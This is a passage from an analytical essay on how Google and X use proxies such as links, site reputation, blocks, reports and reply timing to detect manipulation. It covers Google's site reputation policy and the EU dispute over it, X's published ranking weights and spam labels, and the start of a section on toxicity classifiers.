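Neutralising paid links deters buyers less than penalising them does. Under neutralising, the buyer in the example profits until q reaches 90%. A buyer whose links stop working loses only the money spent on them and the advantage they gave, and can order another batch. Competitors do not get back the customers they lost in the meantime.

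Neutralising links also produces false positives. If Google wrongly ignores honest links, a site loses credit it has earned. This loss is smaller than a demotion, but the owner may find it harder to notice or contest. Google cautions that changes made after a link spam update might not improve a site's ranking.

Google still penalises some sites through manual actions, and its help page says that incoming links can "in some circumstances" affect Google's opinion of a site. In February 2024 Search Engine Roundtable reported on a site owner who blamed a manual action on a legitimate guest article. Site owners also still fear planted links. Search Engine Roundtable describes extortion emails that threaten them with spam links. Such a threat can make money if the recipient believes it, even if the links would have no effect.

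### What manipulation survived

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure how well search engines resist manipulation. They ran 7,392 product queries, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages from a fixed collection by their text.

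They counted affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when readers buy something, and measured features of the text such as how varied its vocabulary was. The two main authors also sorted the sites that appeared most often by hand into categories such as authentic reviews, magazines, review farms and spam.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam among the most frequent sites |
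|---|---:|---:|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the wider collection that ChatNoir searches had affiliate links. On Google and Bing, the average number of affiliate links per page rose steadily towards the top of the results, although the number on any one page did not predict its position.

Google's updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect. Spam sites often disappeared at once or within two weeks, at least for a while. The pages with the most affiliate links in Google's results had far fewer such links after September 2022, and the number dipped again after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Google's results still contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end than at the beginning, and Bing's improved more, though they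 had started out worse. Over the same year, vocabulary became less varied on all the search engines, which Bevendorff and colleagues read as a sign that text quality may not have improved.

These results provide little evidence about neutralising in particular, because six of the eleven major updates in the period concerned product reviews or "helpful content", and Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether link networks had raised the spam sites' rankings. Affiliate links are also only a proxy for poor quality, because honest reviewers earn commission too. Some of the spam sites were probably established domains that their owners had sold or hackers had taken over, which is one way manipulators start again.

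### Rules and measurements since 2025

On 15 May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search service (PPC Land, 2026). The policies also cover spam that users post on other people's sites, although Google acknowledges that owners are often unaware of it. Google has penalised large companies for such spam, including Sprint and Mozilla, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Increase Enforcement On User Generated Content Spam With Penalties?*. Separate rules govern articles that a site publishes for third parties.

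In April 2026 Google added that it may take manual action based on spam reports from the public (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google: We May Use Spam Report Submissions For Manual Actions*, 2026). A rival who can no longer harm a site with links might file false reports instead, but would have to convince a human reviewer.

Recent spam updates have not always concerned links. The one that ran from 26 August to 22 September 2025 did not target link spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025). One site that lost visibility in the August 2026 update generated its product pages automatically from Amazon's data (GSQi, 2026). The next update began on 24 September 2026 and took nearly 14 days, longer than any of the year's three earlier ones (Southern, 2026, *Google Completes September 2026 Spam Update After Nearly 14 Days*). Schwartz (2026, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*)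 warned of possible collateral damage when it began.

Link networks still exist. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined sites that Google returned under a warning about low-quality results. It found hundreds of keyword-heavy sites that belonged to a single project and linked heavily to one another. The wider network of links around the results showed some signs of coordination.

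*User First Intelligence* (2026), one of the newest measurements, accidentally came close to testing the effect of unwanted links. While the study was tracking search positions, an automated network began linking to the material under study. Between 53.1% and 63.4% of the positions recorded on day 75 dated from after the network began linking. The study could not establish whether the links helped, harmed or had no effect, partly because Google's September spam update fell in the same period.

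Google's results have also become harder for outsiders to measure. *User First Intelligence* cites trade press reports that Google has been sending altered result pages to suspected rank trackers, tools that automatically record search positions, since September 2026. Ahrefs put the share of affected pages at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without permission, including those that check rankings. Bevendorff and colleagues relied on a year of automated collection. Anyone repeating their study now would first have to establish that the collected pages were the ones ordinary users see.

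## Third-party articles: Google's helpful content and site reputation rules

Sellers can benefit from another site's standing in Google's rankings by buying a link from that site or paying it to publish their page. The second method works because Google generally assumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. A casino guide may therefore rank higher on a respected medical site than on its own site. The same assumption can hurt a good page if Google rates the rest of the site poorly.

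Independent reviewers made that complaint about the helpful content system, which Google introduced in 2022. They also complained that the commercial sections of famous magazines kept outranking them. In 2024 Google added a site reputation abuse policy, which covered some of those sections.

### Scoring whole sites

Google built its helpful content system to lower the ranking of pages written mainly to attract search traffic. Google cannot observe why someone wrote a page, so it used an automated classifier to estimate this from the content and applied the result to the whole site. Even useful pages could therefore rank lower if their site had a lot of apparently unhelpful material. Google strengthened the system in September 2023 and merged it into its core ranking systems in March 2024.

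One of the best-documented complaints came from HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers. It buys the products with its own money, tests them with incense sticks and earns a commission when readers buy through its links (Owen, 2024). HouseFresh (2024) reported that Google's March 2024 core update had cut its search traffic by 91%. Since October 2023, its daily visitors from Google had fallen from 4,000 to 200, and most of those 200 had included the site's name in their search. Its guide to the best budget air purifiers had ranked second for that search since May 2023. After the update, it ranked far below general lists from big media sites, many of which included products costing over $1,000, and below 64 product listings from Google Shopping.

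These are HouseFresh's own figures, and they do not isolate the effect of the helpful content system. The March update changed several ranking systems at once, and the shopping listings would have pushed any review further down the page. A steep fall in traffic does not prove that Google had penalised the site, because a site can also lose its place when Google starts to favour others.

HouseFresh could not find out what had counted against it. SEO professionals suggested its affiliate links, its practice of choosing topics from common search queries, and even its frequent use of the word "air". None of these distinguishes an honest reviewer from a manipulator. The magazines that outranked HouseFresh also earned commission, and anyone who wants to answer readers' questions has reason to find out what they search for. Other independent sites deleted articles or "de-optimised" them, hoping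 to recover. HouseFresh at first refused because it expected to lose visitors from other search engines. Honest site owners thus bore the kind of burden described in models of strategic classification, but without knowing which rule they were trying to satisfy.

HouseFresh recovered much of its traffic after Google's August 2024 core update. Its founder, Danny Ashton, wrote in the comments under the article that the site had by then made its titles more editorial and removed the worst-affected pages, but he doubted that these changes caused the recovery. He credited a change by Google, which he believed had followed a call in which the managing editor, Gisele Navarro, explained the site's testing to Google's engineers. He added that many smaller sites about air purifiers had benefited from the same update. Another site owner commented that their traffic had not recovered at all.

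Google said that it wanted to show useful work by small and independent sites and that the August update took account of feedback from site owners. It held a Web Creator Summit in October 2024, but PPC Land (2026) reports that publishers who attended said they were ignored afterwards.

### Why large publishers kept ranking

HouseFresh's other complaint was that Google let well-known publications rank for almost any subject. Its main example was Forbes, a business magazine. HouseFresh found thousands of articles about cats and dogs on the Forbes website, most of them in a section that earned commission on pet insurance. That section attracted an estimated 1.1 million visitors a month. HouseFresh argued that Forbes had published the articles to build authority on pets, at the expense of specialist sites that had covered them for years.

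Some publications did not produce their own commercial pages. The owner of Sports Illustrated said that an outside company, AdVon Commerce, had supplied product reviews on its site. HouseFresh competes with such publishers for readers and commission, so it is not neutral. Its complaint still identifies a weakness in judging a page by the site it appears on, since a magazine can earn a reputation with its journalism and then use that reputation to sell something else.

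### How Google worded the policy

Google announced its site reputation abuse policy on 5 March 2024 and began enforcing it on 6 May. The policy targets a practice often called parasite SEO. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a payday loan scammer who pays a respected website to publish their content and links. Searchers then mistake the scammer's page for the trusted site's own work, and Google's systems treat it as such.

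The early policy, as Search Engine Journal quotes it, covered third-party content that a site published "with little or no first-party oversight", meaning oversight by the host site. In September 2024 Google explained that close oversight required the host's employees, or freelancers working for them, to produce unique content. Using a white-label service, which supplies material for the host to publish under its own name, did not qualify if the service mainly redistributed content to manipulate rankings.

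Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines the abuse as hosting third-party pages "in an attempt to abuse search rankings" through the host's own ranking signals. On 19 November 2024 Google stopped accepting the host's oversight as a defence and applied the policy "regardless of whether there is first-party involvement or oversight of the content". Google had examined licensing deals, part-ownership and other arrangements, and concluded that no amount of involvement by the host changed the third-party nature of the content.

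Google defines third-party content broadly, as anything made by an entity separate from the host site, such as users, freelancers, white-label services and other people the host does not employ directly. Under the current wording of its site reputation policy, a page is in violation if a site hosts it "mainly because of" the site's established ranking signals. A freelance theatre review in a newspaper is therefore third-party content, but it does not break the policy unless the newspaper publishes it to exploit its own ranking. Google also exempts news agency reports, forum posts, opinion columns and advertising features that a publication promotes to its own readers.

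Google enforces the policy through manual actions, and Search Engine Journal reported in November 2025 that Google had so far used no other method. If a human reviewer finds a breach in part of a site, Google can lower that part in its results or remove it while leaving the rest of the site alone. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for site owners, and the owner can request reconsideration.

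A site owner can keep the offending pages out of search results with a "noindex" tag, but must still ask Google to lift the manual action. Moving the pages to another part of the same domain does not solve the problem, and Google may treat it as evasion and penalise more of the site. Moving them to a new domain with no reputation is usually acceptable, as long as the old addresses do not redirect there. Google therefore does not object to the pages ranking on their own merits.

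### Where the proxy and the harm come apart

Google's site reputation policy is meant to stop pages from ranking on a reputation they did not earn, and its main proxy for that harm is who produced the page. To violate the policy, the page must also have been published to exploit the host's ranking. Google has to infer that purpose, and it does not take a site's own account of how it produced the content at face value.

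A rule that looked only at who wrote a page would treat two of Google's examples alike, though third-party authorship coincides with harm only in the first. In that example, an educational site publishes sponsored reviews of payday loans by an outside company that distributes the same page to other sites. In the second, a news site starts a cooking section in which a freelancer interviews celebrity chefs. The freelancer is a third party and the pages carry affiliate links, but the interviews are original, the news site takes responsibility for them, and Google says it would probably not act.

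The harm can also occur without a third party, since a specialist site can lose its place to a publisher's pages whoever employs their author. HouseFresh pointed out that a publisher could give the same work to its own staff, and that U.S. News & World Report was advertising for a commerce editor to publish 70 to 80 content updates a month. A company can also become the first party by buying an entire publication, even if the writers who built its reputation no longer work there. According to HouseFresh, the new owner of the sports blog Deadspin dismissed all its writers and announced that the site would refer readers to gambling sites.

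Publishers say the rule also penalises legitimate work. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, relates a case described by Richard Reeves, who runs the Association of Online Publishers. One publisher ended its contracts with outside coupon suppliers as soon as Google announced the policy, and brought the work in-house. It still received a manual action, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Without the publisher's name or Google's reasons, readers can't tell whether Google made a mistake or concluded that the section still depended on outsiders.

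Reeves also complained that publishers did not know whether Google was tracking their ratio of freelancers to staff. Publishers that had lost income were cutting staff and using more freelancers, while trying to earn money from new commercial sections, where using freelancers had become a risk. The proxy affected hiring decisions that had nothing to do with deceiving searchers.

About a week after enforcement began, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had lifted manual actions from sites that had given up search traffic to their coupon pages, either by hiding those sections from search or by deleting the content. The publishers' compliance does not show whether their coupons were any worse than those that replaced them in the results.

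### The case before the European Commission

Google extended its manual actions to several European countries in January 2025. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission that the policy penalised websites unfairly, and three associations of European publishers raised similar objections. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest online platforms.

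The investigation concerned two of those duties, Articles 6(5) and 6(12), which require Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking and to businesses' access to its search engine. The Commission said that Google appeared to be demoting news sites and other publishers when they carried content from commercial partners. It called such content a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA, or up to 20% for a repeat offence.

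The publishers' main objection was that Google's dominance left them no realistic way to refuse its terms. Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, also accused Google of trying to take over affiliate marketing, and said it had launched its own coupon services directly after penalising its rivals. If true, that would give Google a commercial motive, but it would not show that the coupon pages deserved their rankings.

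Google replied that the policy stopped sites from paying their way past competitors, and that many smaller publishers supported it. It also said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy "valid, reasonable, and applied consistently", though a policy can be applied consistently and still rest on a poor proxy. Google did not name the court or explain the court's reasoning in its statement, so it is hard to judge how far the ruling bears on the DMA.

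Some critics of Google did not side with the large publishers. PPC Land reports that Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, accused the Commission of defending the revenue these publishers earn from spam while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that Google's ranking changes had wiped out. HouseFresh and a newspaper with a coupon section could both say that Google had demoted them unfairly, but a concession to the newspaper might push HouseFresh further down the search results.

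### Separation instead of demotion

On 28 August 2026, after discussions with the Commission, Google announced a compromise. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions for site reputation stopped affecting results on 30 August for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. Outside the EEA, manual actions work as before.

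Separation is a form of neutralising, the approach Google adopted for spam links in 2016. In November 2024, before the European dispute, Google said that some of its systems already treated a section of a site as a standalone site if it was "independent or starkly different" from the main content. Google did not regard the resulting loss of traffic as a demotion.

In an invented example, a coupon section deserves 40 points of ranking strength on its own, and the newspaper that hosts it adds 30, so the section ranks with 70 points if Google takes no action. Separation reduces it to 40, while a manual action might reduce it to 10. An honest section that a reviewer misjudges therefore loses 30 points under separation and 60 under the manual action. For a section with almost no merit of its own, the two treatments could have much the same result, as PPC Land observes.

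Separation, like ignoring spam links, deters less than a penalty. Google says separation is not automatic and a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a publisher that rents out its reputation may keep some of the borrowed 30 points for a while. A seller who needs only a few weeks of high rankings could still profit.

Along with the change in Europe, Google published new criteria that its reviewers apply worldwide. Reviewers consider whether a section's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether somebody takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Reviewers use them to judge whether the host contributed enough for the content to count as fully integrated. In November 2024, Google had said that no amount of involvement by the host made a difference.

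Under these criteria, a publisher can run a coupon section with a specialist supplier and probably avoid a manual action. In Google's example, the publisher helps choose the coupons, mentions some of them in its articles and newsletters, discloses that they are commercial and handles complaints about them. Outside the EEA, Google would probably act against an article on a business publication's website that links to a marketplace for oils containing CBD, a cannabis compound. The article has no named author or editor and copies text from the marketplace, and readers cannot reach it from the publication's menus.

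An honest publisher can meet the new criteria without dismissing its freelancers, which is an improvement on judging pages by who wrote them. But a manipulator can easily add a menu link, a named editor and matching typography. Producing original content or choosing offers for a particular readership takes more work, so those signs should be harder to fake. Whether the new criteria resist manipulation will depend on how much weight reviewers give to each.

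Google said it had adjusted its enforcement and remained committed to the policy. But Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed "the repeal of this policy", according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. He said that Google would no longer demote press publications solely for hosting third-party content, and that the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new rules. Neither announcement said that the investigation had closed. It appears to remain formally open, although the Commission had aimed to finish within 12 months, by mid-November 2026.

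Google also promises sites in the EEA quicker replies to reconsideration requests and fuller explanations of its decisions. Eligible sites that are still dissatisfied can now take the dispute to mediation. Google has lifted the earlier manual actions for results in the EEA and says it does not count them against pages when ranking them there.

### Comparing results across the border

A manual action can now apply to a page when someone searches in London but not when someone searches in Dublin. Researchers could use this difference to test whether manual actions improve search results. The year-long study of product searches by Bevendorff and colleagues can't be used for this because it ended in September 2023, before the site reputation policy existed.

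The early evidence came from individual searches. In January 2025 the German SEO writer Christian Kunz checked results for coupon codes, including a search for a discount at the fashion retailer Zalando. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) reported that news websites had filled many of the top places, but their third-party coupon pages had since disappeared. Another observer found that almost all the white-label coupon projects had disappeared from an Italian search. These examples suggest that Google could remove the pages it was targeting, but they don't show whether searchers found working discounts more easily afterwards.

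A stronger test would run the same queries in the same language inside and outside the EEA, for example in Germany and Switzerland. People who did not know where each result came from would check whether the coupons worked and the product advice was sound. If the researchers had also collected results before 30 August, they could compare how quality changed in each country, which would help account for spam updates that reached both, such as the one in August 2026.

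Other changes that Google makes only in Europe could still distort the comparison. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and gave it 60 days to correct this. Changes made to meet that deadline could alter European results within weeks of the site reputation change. The test would also compare manual actions with separation, so equally good results in both countries would not show that Google could safely let pages keep the reputation they borrow.

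## Reports, blocks and reply labels: the ranking system of X

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, publishes the weights that its ranking system gives to likes, replies, blocks and reports, whereas Google does not disclose how much ranking a site loses when it breaks a spam rule. Outsiders can therefore calculate how these signals affect a post's ranking on X, though a popular version of the calculation is wrong.

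Blocks and reports are proxies for abusive or unwanted content. Other users supply them, so a hostile group can use them against an author, much as a website's rival can plant links to harm it. X also penalises proxies drawn from an author's own behaviour, such as replying to a stranger's post within seconds.

### How X scores a post

X's For You feed mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from strangers. One AI model ranks them all, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the description that accompanies the code. For each post, the model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August 2026 code, counts about sixty such predictions. The system multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

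score = Σ w(a) × P(a)

Here a is an action, P(a) is the predicted probability that the viewer will take it, and w(a) is its weight. Unwelcome actions, such as reports, have negative weights, so a higher predicted probability of a report lowers the score.

Twitter used the same kind of formula when it first published its code in spring 2023. According to PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media tools, negative feedback (blocking or muting the author, or asking to see less) had a weight of −74 in that release, and a report had a weight of −369. Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that a release in May 2026 referred to more than sixty parameters, including the weight for reports, but left out their values. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), dates the publication of the working values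 to 13 August 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A weight's effect depends on the predictions of the model it is used with, and X has replaced its model since 2023. The smaller weight for reports in 2026 therefore does not mean that X takes them less seriously.

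### Planted blocks and reports

In 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let viewers teach the system what they did not want to see. The high weight also gave people a reason to send negative feedback about anyone they wanted to silence.

In April 2023 the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws in software, gained an entry for Twitter's recommendation algorithm. CVE-2023-29218 describes an attack in which many accounts coordinate to unfollow, mute, block and report a target, which lowers the target's reputation score. The entry classes this as a denial of service and states that attackers used it in March and April 2023. Twitter disputed that it was a vulnerability, saying that allowing these actions and letting them affect ranking was a conscious design decision.

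Twitter had reason to count blocks in its ranking. An account that thousands of unconnected people block is probably doing something they dislike, and a system that ignored their blocks would keep showing them that account's posts. But the same design lets an organised group demote someone who has done nothing wrong. The entry gives no measurements of how much reach any target lost.

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a more elaborate operation from Facebook, a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some members set up fake accounts that copied a target's name, then reported the real account as the impostor. They were fabricating a proxy for impersonation, since a platform that finds two accounts for one person has reason to suspect one of them. Meta described these as attempts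 to get people removed, so the case shows that groups organise mass reporting but not how often it succeeds.

On X, the evidence from victims is weaker. A writer for Byline Times (2025) noticed bots replying to the writer's posts and then immediately blocking the writer's account. The economic historian Phil Magness, who had seen the same thing, suggested that the aim was to make the account look widely blocked to the algorithm. The writer's likes and reposts did fall, but the writer acknowledges that it is hard to know whether Magness was right. Spammers might also block people simply to make it harder for them to notice and report the replies.

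### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

After the August release, many people repeated the misreading that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. On the day of the release, Malk warned in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post." The misreading predates the current code. In 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, repeated a calculation that a reply was worth 27 retweets.

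The formula contains no count of likes or reports. As JOPR explains, the weights multiply the probability that one viewer will take an action, and a comment in the code now warns against the 468 calculation. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post. The like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the score. If the model also gives the viewer a 0.02% chance of reporting the post, the report subtracts 0.0002 × 234 = 0.0468. With some other invented predictions, the sum might look like this:

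| Action | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | +0.0250 |
| Reply | 1% | 5 | +0.0500 |
| Copying the link | 0.1% | 20 | +0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43.2 | −0.0432 |
| Report | 0.02% | −234 | −0.0468 |
| Total | | | +0.0050 |

Reports need a large weight because they are rare. For every 10,000 viewers like this one, the model predicts 500 likes and 2 reports. With a weight of −0.5, the report term would lower the post's score by only 0.0001, too little to affect the order of a feed.

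The figure of 468 means that, across many viewers, one predicted report offsets 468 predicted likes. An actual report does not subtract 234 from the post's score, because the system calculates the score for each viewer from the model's predictions for that viewer. By early December 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 331 because X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and left that of a report at −234.

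The sum is not the final score. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the result into a narrow band just above zero, below every post whose sum was not negative. It also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and reduces the score of each further post by the same author. If n of the author's posts already rank higher in the same feed, the multiplier is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

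so the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. Here the proxy is very close to the harm. X wants to stop one author from crowding a feed, and it counts that author's posts in the feed. A service that has to post often loses some reach but can't lose its account this way.

### What planted reports can still do

The predictions differ from viewer to viewer, so a group cannot lower a post's score for everyone by a fixed amount per report. The model uses each viewer's recent behaviour, so people who report an author may mainly keep that author out of their own feeds.

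Coordinated reports may also change the model's predictions for other viewers. JOPR cautions that such reports could still affect the model's training, as well as moderation and safety systems outside the formula. Suppose X trains the next version of the model on records that include a few hundred planted reports, and the predicted chance that an ordinary viewer will report the author rises from 0.02% to 0.04%. In the example above, the total falls from 0.005 to −0.0418 and the post drops into the bottom band, although the 5% chance of a like has not changed.

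How far the damage spreads would depend on how well the model can distinguish the attackers from other viewers. If the attackers all follow the same accounts and have never liked the target author's posts, the model may learn that only similar users report that author. Attackers who first spend some weeks behaving like the author's usual audience would be harder to distinguish. Small authors are probably more exposed, because the model has fewer genuine reactions to offset the attackers'.

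The published formula disproves the claim about 468 likes but leaves open whether mass reporting reduces an account's views. Researchers could test this more easily than they could test planted links on Google, because X displays view counts on posts. They would recruit volunteers, have a group of accounts block and report a randomly chosen half of them, and compare the two halves' views over the following weeks.

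### Stricter spam filters for strangers

A separate set of rules determines whether X shows a post, hides it behind a warning or drops it. These rules are stricter when the viewer does not follow the author. JOPR counts 26 checks that no longer apply once the viewer follows the author.

Some of the extra checks rely on "high recall" spam classifiers. Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter catches, and a filter with high recall misses less spam but produces more false positives. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 posts are spam. A filter with lower recall catches 60% of the spam and flags 0.5% of the legitimate posts, while a high-recall filter catches 95% and flags 5%.

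| Filter | Spam posts caught | Spam posts missed | Honest posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 6,000 | 4,000 | 450 | about 93% |
| High recall | 9,500 | 500 | 4,500 | about 68% |

X's spam filter hides posts from strangers but not from followers, which is sensible because followers have asked to see an account's posts and strangers will not miss a post they never knew existed. However, a false positive does more harm to small accounts. An honest author with 50,000 followers still reaches most of the intended audience, while a newcomer with 50 followers loses almost everyone who might have seen the post. X tries to help such newcomers by lifting an occasional post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed, but a post that the spam filter hides from strangers cannot benefit.

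### When a reply counts as spam

Replying to a popular post lets an account reach people who don't follow it. Search Engine Journal reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described one wave of spam in which most of the accounts posted chatbot-style commentary about artificial intelligence, hoping to grow and then sell promotion to AI companies. X cannot observe that motive in a reply, so it looks for signs such as speed, repetition and machine-written text.

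One of X's detectors looks for groups of accounts that spam a thread together. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* traces how it worked in the code of 13 August 2026. The detector first skips any thread whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers, since spam there reaches few people. It also skips replies from government accounts and from accounts with a high internal reputation. A language model then reads the thread and lists the posts it suspects. Three hand-written checks follow:

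- The newest reply must be on the list.
- The list must contain at least two posts.
- The thread's original author must not already have replied to the newest reply's author.

If the finding is not overturned, X sets the ranking score of the flagged replies to zero and normally adds the label "RiskyHighVizReply", which can limit who sees them.

The third check is harder for a spammer to pass than checks on wording or timing, because a spammer replying to a celebrity's post can't easily make the celebrity answer. Honest repliers often get no answer either, so the check protects only some of them. X had already used invitation as a test in February 2026, when it stopped software from posting replies through its programming interface unless the original author had mentioned or quoted the account. *X API blocks automated spam replies* (Cubbins, 2026) quotes Bier describing this as closing "the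 front door".

Other labels apply to single replies and last 30 days. One marks replies that arrive within seconds of a stranger's post. Another, which the code calls "llm slop", marks replies to large accounts that look as if a language model wrote them, and a third marks gibberish. X exempts large accounts from these labels. An ordinary football fan who reacts immediately to a goal therefore shows the same sign as a bot, and so does someone who uses a chatbot to write in a second language.

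A quick answer in a conversation is even less suspicious. On 24 November 2026 X began exempting a reply from these labels if the post it answered mentioned the replier by username. But suppose Ana comments on a club's announcement, Ben asks her a question underneath without typing her username, and she answers within seconds. Ana could still get a label for fast-reply spam. In early December X extended the exemption to users answering someone else's reply to them, which covers Ana. A week earlier, X's own test of the code passed only if such replies were not exempt.

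The December exemption is easier to exploit than the one for mentions by a thread's original author would be. An operator with two accounts can reply to the first from the second, then answer from the first at any speed. X does not exempt people who reply to themselves, but a spammer can easily get a second account. The detector for coordinated spam might still catch the pair, because it looks for two or more suspicious posts in the same thread. If both accounts evade it, the exemption will have spared honest users but added some false negatives.

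### Posts that fish for replies

X's weights also encourage people to ask for reactions. In August, a predicted reply counted ten times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted copy of the post's link counted forty times as much. On 19 November 2026, X added labels, initially switched off, for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In early December, its system started checking these labels on the 200 leading candidate posts for each feed. This sequence fits the pattern in which people game a reward and the platform then penalises the gaming. It does not show that publishing the weights caused the problem, since people were asking for replies long before August.

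According to X, the ranking does not count predicted replies to a post with the reply label. The labels for shares and clicks work the same way, and a post that fishes for replies also gets the click label. The public code omits the final switch, so outsiders can't confirm that X has put the rule into effect.

Ignoring the replies neutralises them, much as Google neutralises spam links. But Google aims to ignore only the suspicious links, whereas X would ignore every predicted reply, including those from people with something to say, such as colleagues answering a doctor who asks how they treat a rare complication. In the worked example, the reply term contributes 0.05. Without it, the total falls from 0.005 to −0.045, so a barely acceptable post joins those at the bottom even though X has applied no explicit penalty.

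X has also written a cruder rule that it has not switched on. The rule would cut the score of a post by a stranger by 70% if reposts exceeded 7% of likes, or if an unusually large number of people clicked the link. The code's name for this signal is "negativity", presumably because people repost things that anger them without liking them. But people also repost appeals to find a missing child without liking them, so the rule could penalise those too.

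### Checking for restrictions

Users have long suspected X of "shadowbanning", which usually means demoting an account without telling its owner. Alongside the August code, X released Under the Hood, a tool that shows users the labels on their posts and account. According to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), X first offered the tool to a random group of accounts at least one year old.

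Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) shows what the tool produced for one account. The report covered July and listed 383 posts. Two were labelled SPAM_HIGH_RECALL and, according to the report, X had hidden them from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The account itself had no labels. The file did not identify the two posts, so the user could not tell whether the filter had made a mistake or what to change.

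Roboin Blog suspects that X withholds such detail to prevent abuse. Monthly totals do slow spammers' testing of the filters, but an operator with a hundred eligible accounts could use a different style of spam on each and compare the reports, which someone with one account cannot do. Washenko (2026) reported in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that X extended the tool in September 2026 to restrictions it had made under local laws.

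The tool can also miss a demotion. Clayton Bax, who writes the blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, found that when X's code classifies a reply as spam, it skips the label if the reply comes from a government account or one with a high internal reputation, but still sets the reply's ranking score to zero. This can happen in threads where the original author or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. Since X stores the score separately from the labels, a tool that lists only labels would not show the demotion. Bax had not seen a report from the tool and could not tell how often the code sets a score to zero without adding a label.

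Such a gap could have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear reason when they restrict a post's visibility, including by demoting it. This duty would apply to a score of zero whether or not the score had a label.

### What X does not publish

The released code shows which model receives a suspicious thread and what happens to the model's answer, but it doesn't include the prompts that tell the model what to look for. X removed them "to reduce gameability", according to a code comment reported in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, adds that X left out some rule files and replaced several severity cutoffs with the dummy value 9.99.

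X has a reasonable case for withholding the prompts, because spammers who read them could rewrite a message until it escaped detection. But the secrecy also prevents honest users from learning why a particular reply looked like spam. The material X does publish is of some use to spammers too, since it shows that the coordinated-spam detector ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers.

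Outsiders also cannot calculate the score of a real post, because X released only a small version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes, and its feeds use a larger one. They can check the multiplication in the formula, but they have to rely on X for the predicted probabilities. When a language model scores a reply, the code can store the model's reasoning, but only the last 500 characters.

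## Offensive words: automated hate speech and terrorism filters

Automated filters for hate speech and terrorism treat certain words as a proxy for abuse because platforms can read a post but cannot observe whether its author means to hurt anyone. A gay man who jokingly greets a friend with an anti-gay slur uses the same word as someone shouting it at him in the street, and a careful racist can avoid slurs altogether.

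### How a toxicity classifier works

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect posts, ask people to label each one as toxic or harmless, and train a model to predict those labels. "Toxic" usually means rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is broader than hate speech, which discriminates against a group. The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Jigsaw has also released labelled data for other researchers, including about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017.

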